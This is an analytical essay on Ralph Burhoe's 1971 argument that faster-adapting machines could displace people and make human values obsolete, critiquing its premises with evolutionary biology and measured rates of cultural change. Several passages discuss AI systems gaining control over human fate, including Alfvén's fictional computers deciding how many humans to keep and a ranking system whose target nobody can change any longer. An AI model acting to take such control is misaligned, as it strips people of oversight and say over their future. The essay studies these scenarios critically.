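# Whether advanced computers could make human values and cultural life obsolete

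## The argument and where it comes from

The idea that advanced computers could make human values obsolete rests on an argument about evolution. According to this argument, machines that learn and adapt faster than people would replace them as the leading form of life, meaning the kind of being whose choices most determine what happens to the others. Human goals would then no longer shape events, and people would find little to do in pursuit of them. The argument is about displacement, in which people lose their leading place or their influence over the future to machines, whether or not they die out.

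The American scholar Ralph Wendell Burhoe presented the argument on 29 December 1971 at a symposium on people and machines, during the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Philadelphia. Burhoe taught theology and the sciences at a Unitarian seminary in Chicago and had helped to found *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. In 1980, according to the Zygon Center, he became the first American to receive the Templeton Prize for Progress in Religion. He had been in touch since the late 1940s with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener, that was comparing brains with computers. Their field was cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. *Zygon* published Burhoe's paper, *Evolving Cybernetic Machinery and Human Values*, in 1972. It uses the vocabulary of cybernetics to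 discuss human purposes and computing machines in the same terms.

### Values as goals, and the three stores of information

Burhoe uses "values" to mean the goals that show in behaviour. His model is body temperature, which the body's feedback systems work continually to hold at a norm of 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit. Eight months before the Philadelphia meeting, his *What Specifies the Values of the Man-Made Man?* had defined values as "the ends or goals toward which men tend to move", and had placed them on a scale that runs from plants turning towards the sun up to the norms of whole societies.

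The definition treats a value as a fact about how a system works, which an outside observer can check. It deliberately leaves aside whether the goal deserves anyone's loyalty. Burhoe holds that the evolving system of life as a whole is the ultimate value and that all others serve it. A reader can reject that view and still accept the definition, and the argument about computers can start from the definition alone.

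Burhoe traces the goals to three stores of learned information of very different ages. The oldest is the genotype, the DNA that has accumulated instructions for building organisms over about a billion years, including basic likes and dislikes about food, sex and warmth. New instructions arise from copying errors and the reshuffling of parents' genes, and most of them fail.

Natural selection sorts these entries whenever individuals vary, their offspring inherit the differences, and some variants leave more copies than others. For example, if a few head lice happen to tolerate the insecticide in a shampoo, they survive the wash and lay eggs. Their young inherit the tolerance, and after some years the shampoo stops working, without anyone choosing the tolerant lice or any louse learning to resist the insecticide.

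Burhoe's second store is culture, which he calls the "culturetype" by analogy. It consists of the languages, techniques, customs and beliefs that people acquire by imitation and teaching, and it is held partly in tools and books. He puts its age at more than a million years. Culture evolves as people learn and pass on some ideas, skills and customs more than others. For example, a cook uses less yeast in her bread and leaves the dough overnight. Neighbours who like the loaf ask how she made it, and ten years later half the street bakes that way. She changed the recipe at least partly on purpose, and the change spread to people who were not her children. Burhoe observes that genetic learning has been far slower and more wasteful, since it works by weeding out most of the organisms that carry a novelty.

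Genes and culture have come to depend on each other. The peoples of the Arctic never evolved a polar bear's resistance to cold, because they had clothing, houses and fire. Inoculation protects populations that are genetically vulnerable to a disease. The more people inherit through culture, Burhoe reasons, the less they depend on the fitness of their genes. But human beings have lived with culture for so long that they probably could not survive without it.

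The individual brain is the third store. It combines what genes and culture supply with the person's own experience, and it can also produce something new. Burhoe likens it to an erasable blackboard. A person making a decision imagines a possible action and compares the likely result with what she wants. If it falls short, she erases it and tries another, and she acts only once she has found one that works. If her picture of the world is accurate, she can fail a thousand times in imagination and still succeed at the first real attempt, which makes this search far more efficient than random trial.

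People's approval of something, whether in theory or in their own community, is still provisional. Burhoe compares human preferences to a lower court whose verdicts can be overturned by a higher court, which is what actually happens afterwards. A population may enthusiastically take up a pleasure-giving drug, neglect what social life requires, and fail as a population. He thinks the two courts mostly agreed in the past because natural selection had shaped the preferences. The comparison matters for everything he goes on to say about computers, because it allows for people to keep all their values, sincerely and unanimously, and still lose the position those values once won for them.

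### What computers add

If goals consist of information and feedback, they don't require a biological body. Burhoe saw the computer as a machine that does the same kind of work as the brain, using electronic circuits instead of nucleic and amino acids. He listed drawing logical conclusions, translating languages, playing games, operating factories, flying aircraft and reprogramming themselves among the things computers could do in 1971, though he overstated several of these abilities. He wrote that "our theories tell us" computers could also repair themselves, copy themselves and evolve much faster than brains. He cited a single article on the evolution of programs.

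Current AI systems make the comparison more concrete. The language model behind a chatbot is a program with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it computes from a given input. Engineers begin with random weights and have the program predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, people, other models or automatic checks score the system's answers and actions, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The finished weights are stored in a file that a company can quickly copy to thousands of computers. Every copy has whatever the original acquired in training, whereas each human child has to learn to read from the beginning. When a better model is ready, the company moves its customers to it and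 retires the old one. The new model usually reuses the old one's code, design and training data, and sometimes its weights, and earlier models often help produce it.

Such a series is an AI lineage, and it meets all three conditions for selection: versions differ, later versions inherit from earlier ones, and companies copy some of them far more than others. Unlike with the lice, somebody chooses which versions to copy. Developers do so based on test results, cost and demand, much as a dog breeder decides which animals to mate.

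### Two forerunners

The English writer Samuel Butler noticed the same feature of machines in 1863. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June of that year over the signature "Cellarius", applied Charles Darwin's new theory to levers, watches and steamships. Butler wrote that machines had advanced with "gigantic strides" while plants and animals had advanced slowly. He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals, because people built more of whatever served them. The letter, which appears in full in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

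Butler writes with deadpan humor, regretting that a fertile union between two steam engines still seems remote. He recognizes one obstacle to machine rule, which is that machines cannot reproduce without human help, and he suggests in passing that this dependence would make them kind masters. He closes by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

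Burhoe does not mention Butler. For literary support, he cites the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who won the Nobel Prize in 1970. Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) is a history of the world as someone in the distant future might tell it. He published it in Swedish under the name Olof Johannesson, and SF Encyclopedia's entry *Johannesson, Olof* dates the English translation to 1968. According to Triple Canopy's essay *The Tale of the Big Computer*, the book began when his daughter asked him for a fairy tale for her five-year-old son.

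In Alfvén's history, geology could not produce computers directly, so nature first had to produce animals with nerves, and then people. Human beings prove unable to organise a stable society because advancing technology changes it before anyone has finished studying it, so every reform arrives out of date. The narrator compares this with weather forecasting before computers, when working out the weather three days ahead took longer than three days. The narrator calls the claim the Sociological Complexity Theorem and praises its proof, but Alfvén never supplies one.

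In Alfvén's book, people hand one function after another to computers. Most people then die in a worldwide power failure, because nobody remembers how to provide food or water. The survivors rebuild and leave people out of every vital function. Computers learn to maintain and reproduce themselves, and people live in comfort, but nothing depends on them. Burhoe, who quotes the book for more than two pages, reports that people end up as pets, kept for sentimental reasons. On the last pages, however, the supercomputers are still calculating how many people to keep, if any, and the narrator recalls that people kept some horses after engines replaced them.

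The tale is fiction, so it provides no evidence, and its one theorem is a joke with a serious point. Burhoe took from it a picture of machines taking over by being useful.

### The argument in five premises

Burhoe did not number his steps, and he worked much harder at some of them than at others. Laid out in order, they are these:

1. Human values are goals, which people carry in their genes, their culture and their individual brains.
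2. Machines can pursue goals of this kind, and can copy and improve themselves.
3. Machines adapt faster than people and human cultures do.
4. Whatever adapts faster takes the leading place.
5. Human culture cannot change fast enough to keep a role for people.

The conclusion is that human values and cultural life become obsolete, meaning that they no longer shape what happens or give people anything to do.

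Premise 1 takes up more than a third of the paper. Few biologists or anthropologists would dispute that genes and upbringing shape what people pursue. But the premise also defines values as nothing more than these pursuits, and a philosopher may reject that definition. Premise 2 depends on the same definition, because a machine can have a goal, as a thermostat does, without caring about anything.

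Burhoe offers no measurements to show that machines are faster than people. At the decisive point in his argument, he asks readers to suppose that computers learn and adapt much more easily and quickly than people do. His guesses at when computers might overtake people range from a few decades to a thousand years.

Burhoe supports premise 4 with a reading of natural history. In his account, the "highest" form of life has been, in turn, worms, the first vertebrates, early mammals, apes and people, and the top position changes too quickly for any creature with a fixed nature to occupy it for long. He adds that even without computers, *Homo sapiens* as it now exists will not be flourishing in a million years. The history shows that newcomers have repeatedly displaced older forms, but not that they did so because they adapted faster, or that faster adaptation always has this result. Burhoe gives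 no separate argument for either claim.

Burhoe bases the claim about culture on an analogy with conquest. Anthropologists had described how American Indian societies, among others, broke up when a more powerful culture became dominant in their territory, sometimes with the loss of the whole population. Burhoe expects the encounter with computers to go worse. He thinks people could not adapt simply by learning, and probably not by genetic engineering either, though he hopes that a religion revised in the light of science would sustain their morale. But these societies also faced armies, epidemics and the seizure of their land, so it is impossible to tell from their history how much of the harm came from slow adaptation.

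The full conclusion needs both of the last two premises. If machines adapt faster but this does not put them in the lead, people could go on deciding what the machines are for, as they do with many devices that outperform them. If faster adaptation does put machines in the lead but human culture keeps up well enough, people would come second and still have work that matters to them.

### Why friendly machines do not help

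*Displacement of human intelligence by machine intelligence*, an entry in the Union of International Associations' online catalogue of world problems, includes two fears about advanced computers. One is the usual story of hostile machines that destroy or enslave humanity. The other, quieter fear is that humanity's artificial children will go off to seek their fortunes while their parents "silently fade away".

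Burhoe's argument does not depend on computers being hostile. He considered hostile computers the less likely case because people would do the initial programming. None of the five premises concerns machines' intentions towards people, so proof that all future computers will be benevolent would not weaken any of them.

Burhoe also describes how things would go wrong even if the computers were benevolent. On his account, a person is a system organised around goals, which evolution has adapted to scarcity and struggle. Pleasure and hope are signals within that system that indicate that a strain is easing or where relief lies. If computers removed the strains, the signals would stop, and people with every want supplied would lose the activity that those wants existed to direct. Human values would be lost, Burhoe writes, if computers were to "wine and dine and completely take care of us". He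 presents the account of pleasure as his own reading of brain research, and this part of the argument depends on that reading being correct.

Alfvén had already imagined the political side of this. In his tale, people come to obey computers because the computers give good advice. The machines do not want power, having never needed it, and people feel only gratitude towards them, so no one ever has a reason to resist.

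Burhoe, however, takes friendliness to mean providing for people. He does not discuss the possibility that a machine that understood how much people need something to do might leave some of the work to them, as a good teacher does. Such a machine would get less done than one that did not hold back, and if premise 4 is right, the more productive machine would take the leading place.

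## What "obsolete values" and "leading form of life" could mean

Burhoe's conclusion depends on the terms "obsolete values" and "leading form of life," which can each mean several things. A value can become obsolete in at least four ways, and some of these would be much more troubling than others to the people who hold it. "Leading form of life" is even vaguer, since whether bacteria or people lead depends on the measure. The claim that whatever adapts faster becomes the leading form is plausible on one measure but false on another.

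### Four ways for a value to become obsolete

Calling a value obsolete could mean that it no longer shapes events, that it no longer helps its holders survive, that it gives them nothing to do, or that nobody has a good reason to hold it any more. People tend to confuse these meanings because the standard examples combine several of them. Under the duelling code, for example, a gentleman who ignored an insult in 1800 lost his standing, but a man who sends a challenge today will probably be contacted by the police. The code no longer shapes events or gives anyone anything to do, and it has few defenders.

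While the duelling code was in force, though, it could govern a man's conduct even if he saw little justification for it and it didn't help him survive. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, wrote down his moral and religious objections to duelling shortly before he faced Vice President Aaron Burr in July 1804. He went anyway, because he thought refusing would end his usefulness in public life, and Burr fatally shot him.

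A religion can show the opposite pattern, helping its followers survive without shaping events outside their community. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that restricts its use of modern technology, have almost no say in how the United States is run. But they have large families, most of their children stay in the church, and neighbours help rebuild burned barns. Their faith does shape what happens on their own farms, so anyone who claims that a value has lost its influence needs to specify over what. Their security also depends on other people's decisions. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, and the opposite ruling would have put the community under heavy pressure.

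A value can occupy people for a lifetime even if it does nothing for their survival. Latin has had no native speakers for more than a thousand years, and nobody's survival depends on Latin verse, but students still learn to scan Virgil and a few enthusiasts compose hexameters.

A value can also stop guiding action because its goal has been met, while remaining justified. Health workers vaccinated people against smallpox for decades, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Vaccination was then no longer needed, but no one concluded that the goal had been a mistake.

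The smallpox case helps distinguish two fears that Burhoe expresses almost together. He asks how people will react when they find that computers can accomplish all their purposes, moral and spiritual as well as material, faster and better than they can. In that future, human values still shape events as much as ever because the machines are achieving them, but people, like the vaccinators, are out of work. His comparison with conquered societies describes a different loss, in which people's goals no longer shape events. Someone could welcome machines that cure every disease and still dread machines that pursue other goals.

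### Survival as a judge of values

Burhoe defines values without considering whether they are justified, but he returns to justification with his image of two courts. A novelty is judged first by people's preferences and then by its effects on their survival.

Burhoe's starkest example is a technical discovery that people like but that leads to an atomic holocaust. The higher court can also rule against old preferences that once served people well. For example, a craving for sugar and fat helped people through millennia of scarcity but now makes many people ill.

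This is hard to fault as a description, but Burhoe also makes a claim about what people should value. He writes that human concerns and hopes "have to be where the ultimate power is", and that people are damned if they do not first serve the reality that decides their fate, which he is willing to call God. On that view, if computers displace a human value, that value is no longer justified.

The obvious objection is that what survives may be good, bad or neither. The smallpox virus, for example, outlived many kind people. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), by David Klotz of the Stuttgart Media University, reviews mass extinctions, including the asteroid impact 66 million years ago that eliminated about 76 per cent of species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Great size had served the dinosaurs well until then. If survival determined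 value, large bodies would have been good for more than a hundred million years and then suddenly bad when the asteroid hit.

Philosophers call inferring that something is good from how nature works the naturalistic fallacy. Klotz warns against it in his own argument, and he distinguishes whether a trait helps a species persist from whether it is useful for other ends and whether it is morally good.

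A defender of Burhoe can correctly reply that anyone who values poems or promises has to value survival too, because nobody writes poems or keeps promises after extinction. But although survival is a condition for having other values, that is no reason to judge them by how well they promote it, just as a composer's need to eat is no reason to judge her music by how well it feeds her.

Given this objection, machines' success in displacing people would show that human values had lost influence and perhaps also that they no longer helped people survive. It would not settle whether those values were worth holding.

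### Five measures of leadership

Burhoe explains the "highest" form of life as the most completely evolved form, but that phrase is just as hard to define. There are at least five ways to measure it, and they give very different answers about which form of life is highest.

| | Numbers | Biomass | Persistence | Intelligence | Control over others' fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Far ahead of the rest | About 70 gigatonnes of carbon | 2.7 to 3.5 billion years for cyanobacteria | Minimal | Huge effects, no deliberate choices |
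| Ants | Over a million for each person | Tiny | Over 100 million years | Narrow | Local |
| People | Over 8 billion | Tiny | About 300,000 years | The most general of any species | More than any other species |
| Corporations | Far fewer than people | None of their own | Centuries in a few cases | That of their staff and machines | Large, exercised through people |
| Present AI systems | Depends on what counts as one | None | Often a few years or less for a single model | Very high on some tasks, uneven overall | Growing, mostly under human instructions |

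The number of AI systems is a poor guide to whether they are the leading form of life. A model that runs on ten thousand computers could count as one system or as ten thousand, but its power over people would be the same either way.

Klotz argues for measuring a life form's success by how long it persists. He points out that people usually judge success by technology and culture, which people happen to be good at, and he wants a measure that does not favour intelligence from the start. By his measure, humans have achieved very little so far. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. He also cites research that found that larger-brained mammals have a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Among birds, however, larger-brained species have lower death rates, so a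 trait may help individuals while endangering the species.

His boldest claim is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. This is disputable, because some geologists think that oxygen released by cyanobacteria helped freeze most of the planet more than two billion years ago, which would have endangered the cyanobacteria themselves.

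Klotz acknowledges that success could be measured by geographic range, biomass, number of species or ecological impact instead of persistence. He also notes that the long survival of simple organisms shows that intelligence is unnecessary for lasting success, but does not prove that it is harmful. No species clever enough to deflect an asteroid has yet had to face one, and the 300,000 years that humans have existed are too short a trial. However, he compares a single species with whole groups of species, a problem he does not address. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and it would be fairer to compare the group with mammals, which have existed for about 200 million.

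Even with a fair comparison, persistence would be the wrong measure for Burhoe's argument. Horseshoe crabs survived four mass extinctions before people began catching them for bait and drawing their blood to test medicines. Their numbers now depend partly on fishing regulations set by people. Persistence would also make premise 4 false, because some of the most durable lineages are among the slowest to change. Klotz mentions sulphur bacteria whose form has barely changed in about 2.3 billion years.

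The argument works much better if "leading" means controlling the fate of others through choice. One test is to ask what would change if a given kind of being wanted something else. More than a billion cattle exist because people like beef and milk. If people lost the taste for them, most of the herds would be gone within a generation. If the cattle wanted something different, farmers would only change how they contain them. Cyanobacteria had an enormous effect when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen, but they fail this test because they did not choose to do it.

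Corporations are a harder case. Every employee may privately want something that the firm does not pursue, and a new chief executive faces the same shareholders as the old one. People may therefore lead as a species while few individuals feel that they lead anything. An AI system that ranks videos affects what millions of people watch, but the company still has control because it can change the system's target and get different rankings the next day. The machine would gain control if nobody could change the target any longer, or if everyone depended on the results so heavily that nobody dared to change it.

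### No ladder with a top

Biologists have a more basic objection to the idea of a highest form of life. Evolution produces a branching tree, and every species alive today is at the end of a branch. Present-day bacteria have been evolving for as long as people have. Burhoe's succession from worms to people looks like a ladder because he lists the ancestors of one species in order and stops when he reaches it. A history of ants written the same way would pass through other animals and end with ants. Large brains became more common in some lines of mammals, but Klotz notes that this is a trend within one group. Insects have far smaller nervous systems than mammals but around 200 times as many species.

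This objection doesn't apply to leadership in the sense of control, which requires no ladder, only a relation between kinds of beings at a particular time, like being the largest employer in a town. The position can also be vacant. Neither worms nor early mammals decided what happened to everything else, so for nearly all of the history of life, no form of life held the position that Burhoe expects people to lose.

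This weakens his case for premise 4. He treats the succession as a series of handovers. If people are the first leading form of life, there have been no handovers, and natural history offers no precedent for what happens when a faster competitor appears. The premise may still be true, but it needs other support.

### Whether the machines have to be alive

If only a living thing can be the leading form of life, the definition of life might seem to settle the matter in humanity's favour. A panel that NASA convened in 1994 suggested the best-known working definition, that life is a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The chemist Steven Benner explains in *Q&A* (2010) that "self-sustaining" means that a living thing doesn't need an intelligent keeper to feed it, not that it can go without food.

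Present AI systems meet none of this definition's requirements. They are electronic rather than chemical, people supply their power and repairs, and engineers plan many of the changes from one version to the next, whereas Darwinian variation arises without foresight. Benner points out that if parents could one day choose beneficial changes to their children's DNA, humanity would begin to escape Darwinian evolution and would no longer count as life by this definition. Those people could still control other species, for example by farming cattle and regulating fishing.

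The definition has trouble with ordinary animals too. A mule is usually sterile and so leaves no descendants that could evolve, though Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, defends the definition against this objection. *The essence of life* argues that only lineages evolve, never individual systems, so the definition mixes the two. In astrobiology, *Defining Lyfe in the Universe* raises the worry that a definition fitted to life on Earth will make researchers overlook anything unfamiliar. Benner himself says scientists would revise the definition at once if they met talking aliens that did not satisfy it.

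A machine could displace people whether or not it counts as alive, and it would not need cells or a metabolism. Tractors replaced farm horses without being alive, but they did so under human direction. A machine that displaced its owners would need to act on goals that they no longer controlled.

Considering each part of the definition separately is more useful than arguing about whether to call a machine alive. Whether a machine needs a keeper matters a great deal, because the keeper can stop working. It also matters whether machines vary and inherit traits in ways that allow selection to act on them. A machine could have either property without the other, a difference that the word "alive" would obscure.

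### Four things that could happen to people

Displacement covers four outcomes. Extinction means no people remain. In subordination, people still live and work, but machines decide what the work is for, much as farmers decide for oxen. In marginalisation, machines leave people largely alone, and nothing important depends on what people do. In a merger, people and machines become parts of a larger unit and can no longer thrive separately.

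Burhoe switches between these outcomes without saying so. At one point he compares people to worms that a superior successor steps on without a twinge of conscience. Elsewhere they are pets, or "fossils, breathing for a while" as their creative role declines. Subordinated people would have little influence but plenty to do. Marginalised people might live full lives inside someone else's country, as the Amish do, or they might be as idle as Burhoe's pets. Extinction would leave nobody to hold human values, unless the machines had adopted some of them. Because these outcomes would affect human values so differently, an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the others.

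Burhoe says the least about merger, although he calls the coming period an age of "Man-Computer Symbiosis". Evolutionary biologists have since described more precisely what a merger would involve.

### Merger and the major transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a few major evolutionary transitions, episodes in which the units of evolution changed. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. Two kinds of microbe combined to make the complex cell from which all plants and animals descend. Single cells gave rise to bodies, and some insects formed colonies with a queen and sterile workers. In the transitions that concern individuality, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce as one, and natural selection then acts on the whole.

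For this, the combined units must vary, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them, so a close association is not enough. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that outside conditions, which he calls ecological scaffolding, can impose all three properties on partners that have no tendency to cooperate.

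He illustrates the idea with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green. His colleagues put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mixture and used two samples of about a hundred cells from each to start the next 60. They did this 35 times, and both strains persisted. In a comparison group, where they picked the 30 surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every well. Selecting for yellow had imposed a rule from outside that made each mixed community a unit of selection, even though the bacteria gained nothing by cooperating as individual cells.

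Rainey proposes a similar rule for people. Suppose the law required everyone to carry an AI device and to have its contents copied onto a new device for each child. Each pair of person and device would differ from other pairs, and the children's pairs would resemble their parents'. Selection could favour pairs that work well together, and over time the partners would come to depend on each other until the law was no longer needed. He concludes that AI differs from a hammer in this respect because it learns from its user and responds immediately. He also worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what children inherit.

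Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". The rule may be, but the evolution it is supposed to start would be slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take nearly nine centuries. The experiment also kept the scaffold in place throughout, and the prediction that partners will evolve to stay together without it comes from theoretical models. The inheritance is also doubtful. A child's AI assistant today runs on a model from one of a few companies, which replace it for all their customers at once. It probably has more in common with her classmates' assistants than with the one her mother used at the same age.

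Two years later, Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg asked in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) whether growing interdependence might bring about such a transition. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release about the article, says that people might supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub. It calls the idea speculative and separately warns about AI that evolves on its own. It also gives examples of AI's existing influence on people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. These examples are evidence of dependence, but people have long depended on writing and electricity without merging with them in this sense.

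Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes more carefully. In the first, AI systems could persist and improve without reproducing, and alter the conditions under which people evolve. In the second, they could form their own lineages and enter partnerships with people, as free-living microbes once did with each other. In the third, children could inherit AI from their parents, as he proposed earlier. He places present language models on the first route because he regards retraining as a change within one continuing system. If each new version counts as a descendant of earlier ones, AI lineages already exist. Either way, whether a model continues does not depend on which of its users have children, so a person and a model do not reproduce as a unit.

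Rainey also suggests that businesses could become reproducing units. Firms vary and compete, but they rarely produce offspring that resemble them. If a firm's routines, knowledge and decision procedures were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff to work with it. Competition would favour the combinations of system and staff that copied best. He expects these firms would select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the system's procedures.

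The philosopher of biology Arsham Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, gives reasons for doubting that human groups can become evolutionary individuals. Following the biologist Daniel McShea, he says that one thing can prevail over another by lasting longer, growing larger, or leaving more offspring. Only leaving more offspring builds up complex adaptations, because it tests many varied copies over many generations. Human societies mostly prevail by lasting or growing. He also draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that people learn from many sources at once, so a custom often has no identifiable parent.

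Nejad Kourki's objection concerns human societies and does not apply equally to everything Rainey proposes. Rainey agrees that societies do not leave offspring as beehives do, but his pairs of people and devices would reproduce, since people do. The objection applies more strongly to the business version, because successful firms usually expand and buy competitors rather than reproduce. It would not apply to a firm that an owner could copy like a file, but only if the copies could then develop independently. If a chain's head office updates every branch each night, opening more branches is still growth rather than reproduction.

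If a merger did take place, Rainey sees no reason to expect people to be in charge of it. The complex cell began as a partnership between an archaeon (a microbe that resembles a bacterium) and a true bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which governs the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the energy and has lost most of its genes. The cell needs its mitochondria to live, but that has not given them control of it. Selection acted on the combined cell regardless of where its parts came from, and by the same reasoning, having invented AI would not protect people's position.

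The comparison is limited when applied to values. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual need not also be a single mind. A honeybee colony reproduces as a unit, but each bee has its own brain. People in a merged unit could similarly keep their own thoughts and goals. Those goals might still keep them busy but have very little influence over what the whole unit did.

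Rainey expects this because the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition. That pattern applies to human beings only if their association with AI starts to reproduce as a unit. Otherwise, the history of cells and colonies does not determine how much control people keep. For societies that do not reproduce as units, Nejad Kourki cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who found that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, became large and complex without the top-down control that later states imposed.

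## How fast machines, people and cultures adapt

Premise 3 of Burhoe's argument is that machines adapt faster than people and human cultures do. He asked readers to suppose this, but researchers have since measured how quickly animals, artefacts and AI systems change. These rates of change should not be read directly as adaptation rates. The adaptation rate is how quickly a population closes the gap between its behaviour and what its environment rewards. Hemlines, for example, can rise and fall for a century without closing any such gap.

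### Finches, arrowheads and pop songs

Biologists often state rates of change in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) over a million years. If the walls of a village's pots thicken from 10 to 11 millimetres over a century, their thickness has changed at about 950 darwins. Because the unit measures proportional change, an archaeologist can compare how fast the pots changed with how fast a finch's beak did.

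In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the anthropologist Charles Perreault compared 573 rates of change from the archaeological record with 503 from living and fossil animals. The artefacts include stone arrowheads, clay pipe stems, cooking pots and longhouses, most of them from North America. He used only simple measurements such as length and thickness, and only cases where the same population seemed to have stayed in one place.

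The artefacts' rates of change averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals' 3,187. But in both groups, rates were far higher over short intervals than over long ones, so the averages depend on which intervals are in the sample. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each group and compared the two at the same interval. Over one year, a typical artefact changes at about 22,000 darwins and a typical animal trait at about 14,700. Over a thousand years, the rates are about 349 and 61, which means the artefact's length or thickness typically changes by about 42 per cent and the animal trait by about 6 per cent.

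The measured rate depends on the interval partly because changes often reverse. If a drought leaves only hard seeds, finches with deep beaks survive better, and a biologist who measures the birds before and after the drought will find rapid evolution. When the rains return, smaller beaks may do better again. A biologist who compares birds thirty years apart may therefore find hardly any difference and calculate a very low rate. According to the article *Fluctuating selection*, the total amount of change in animals is nearly the same however long the interval, which suggests that selection keeps traits close to an optimum that moves very slowly.

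Measurement error alone produces the same pattern. If a researcher's measurements are off by a millimetre, the error looks like a millimetre of evolution per year in a one-year study and a thousandth of that in a thousand-year study. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested how much this matters by randomly reassigning the amounts of change in their data to different time intervals. In their largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a model explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in rates when fitted to the real data and an average of 85.6 per cent when fitted to the shuffled data. The decline in rates over longer intervals would therefore look almost the same if the amount of change had nothing to do with time.

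This weakens any conclusion from Perreault's one-year figures but matters less for his thousand-year comparison. This kind of error does not grow with time, and a typical artefact changes by only about 2 per cent in a year even with the error included. The error could account for much of the 42 per cent only if archaeologists measured older finds much less accurately.

In their 2020 paper *The pace of modern culture*, Lambert, Leroi and colleagues found a slower pace in recent culture. They studied 17,094 songs from the US charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*, according to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*. They tracked features such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of the novels. Cosmos explains that they measured change in haldanes.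 One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation, so the measure accounts for how much the members of a population differ. By this measure, the songs, cars, novels and articles changed at about the same pace as Darwin's finches, some moths and an English snail.

Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist, attributes the slow pace to people's love of the familiar. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later and returns to the charts. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected to the comparison because the animals have a new generation about every year, whereas people take decades. He said the fair comparison is with an animal that lives as long as people do. Leroi replied that a song also has a generation of about a year, if the songs it inspires count as its offspring. But he agreed that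 even the slowest cultural objects in the study evolve faster than human bodies. Perreault had found the same when he recalculated his rates per generation, using 20 years as a human generation.

So the two men agree about Burhoe's ranking of culture above genes. Their evidence is much less useful for comparing culture with machines. Leroi had no data on computers or phones, though he expected them to be evolving very fast. Perreault warned that his arrowheads may be a poor guide to social norms and political institutions, the parts of culture that would have to adapt to new machines.

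Culture can also speed up by one measure without changing by another. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that number-one albums used to take more than a month to climb to the top. Now an album that doesn't enter at number one usually never gets there, and the number of albums that reach the top each year has risen from about a dozen to about 40. This doesn't contradict Leroi, because Schneider and Gros measured how quickly one album replaces another, while Leroi's team measured how different the music was. Similarly, AI companies release new models every few months, but the release dates alone don't show how much better suited the new models are to any purpose.

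### Selection, learning and search

Comparing rates of adaptation requires a measure of the gap a population has to close. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026), two finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, build such a measure from a simple model of reproduction and use it to compare three ways of adapting.

Their model can be illustrated by an annual plant that drops some seeds on a hillside and others in a valley. In a wet year the valley floods and only the hillside seeds survive, while in a dry year only the valley seeds survive. If four years out of five are wet, a lineage that puts every seed on the hillside will grow fastest until the first dry year, when it will die out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run puts 80 per cent of its seeds on the hillside, matching the odds of a wet year.

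The share of seeds that a lineage puts on the hillside is its inherited behaviour, f, and the best share is p. Lo and Zhao define growth regret as the growth that a lineage loses in each generation because f differs from p. They measure growth by the average logarithm of the factor by which the lineage multiplies, which gives the formula

growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If the best behaviour is 0.8 and the inherited one is 0.5, growth regret is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19 per generation. Each generation, the lineage typically multiplies by a factor about 18 per cent smaller than it would with the best behaviour. After ten generations, it is typically about a seventh the size of a lineage that started at the same size and used the best behaviour.

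If the lineage halves its gap in each generation, moving from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.725, its regret drops from 0.19 to about 0.05 and then to about 0.015. Each halving removes nearly three quarters of the regret because, close to the best behaviour, regret depends on the square of the gap, so the last small errors add very little to it.

To study adaptation, Lo and Zhao permanently change the odds of a wet year, so that the old behaviour no longer suits the environment. A small part of the population already happens to have the behaviour that is now best, and the rest have the old one. The outcome depends on how the population can adapt.

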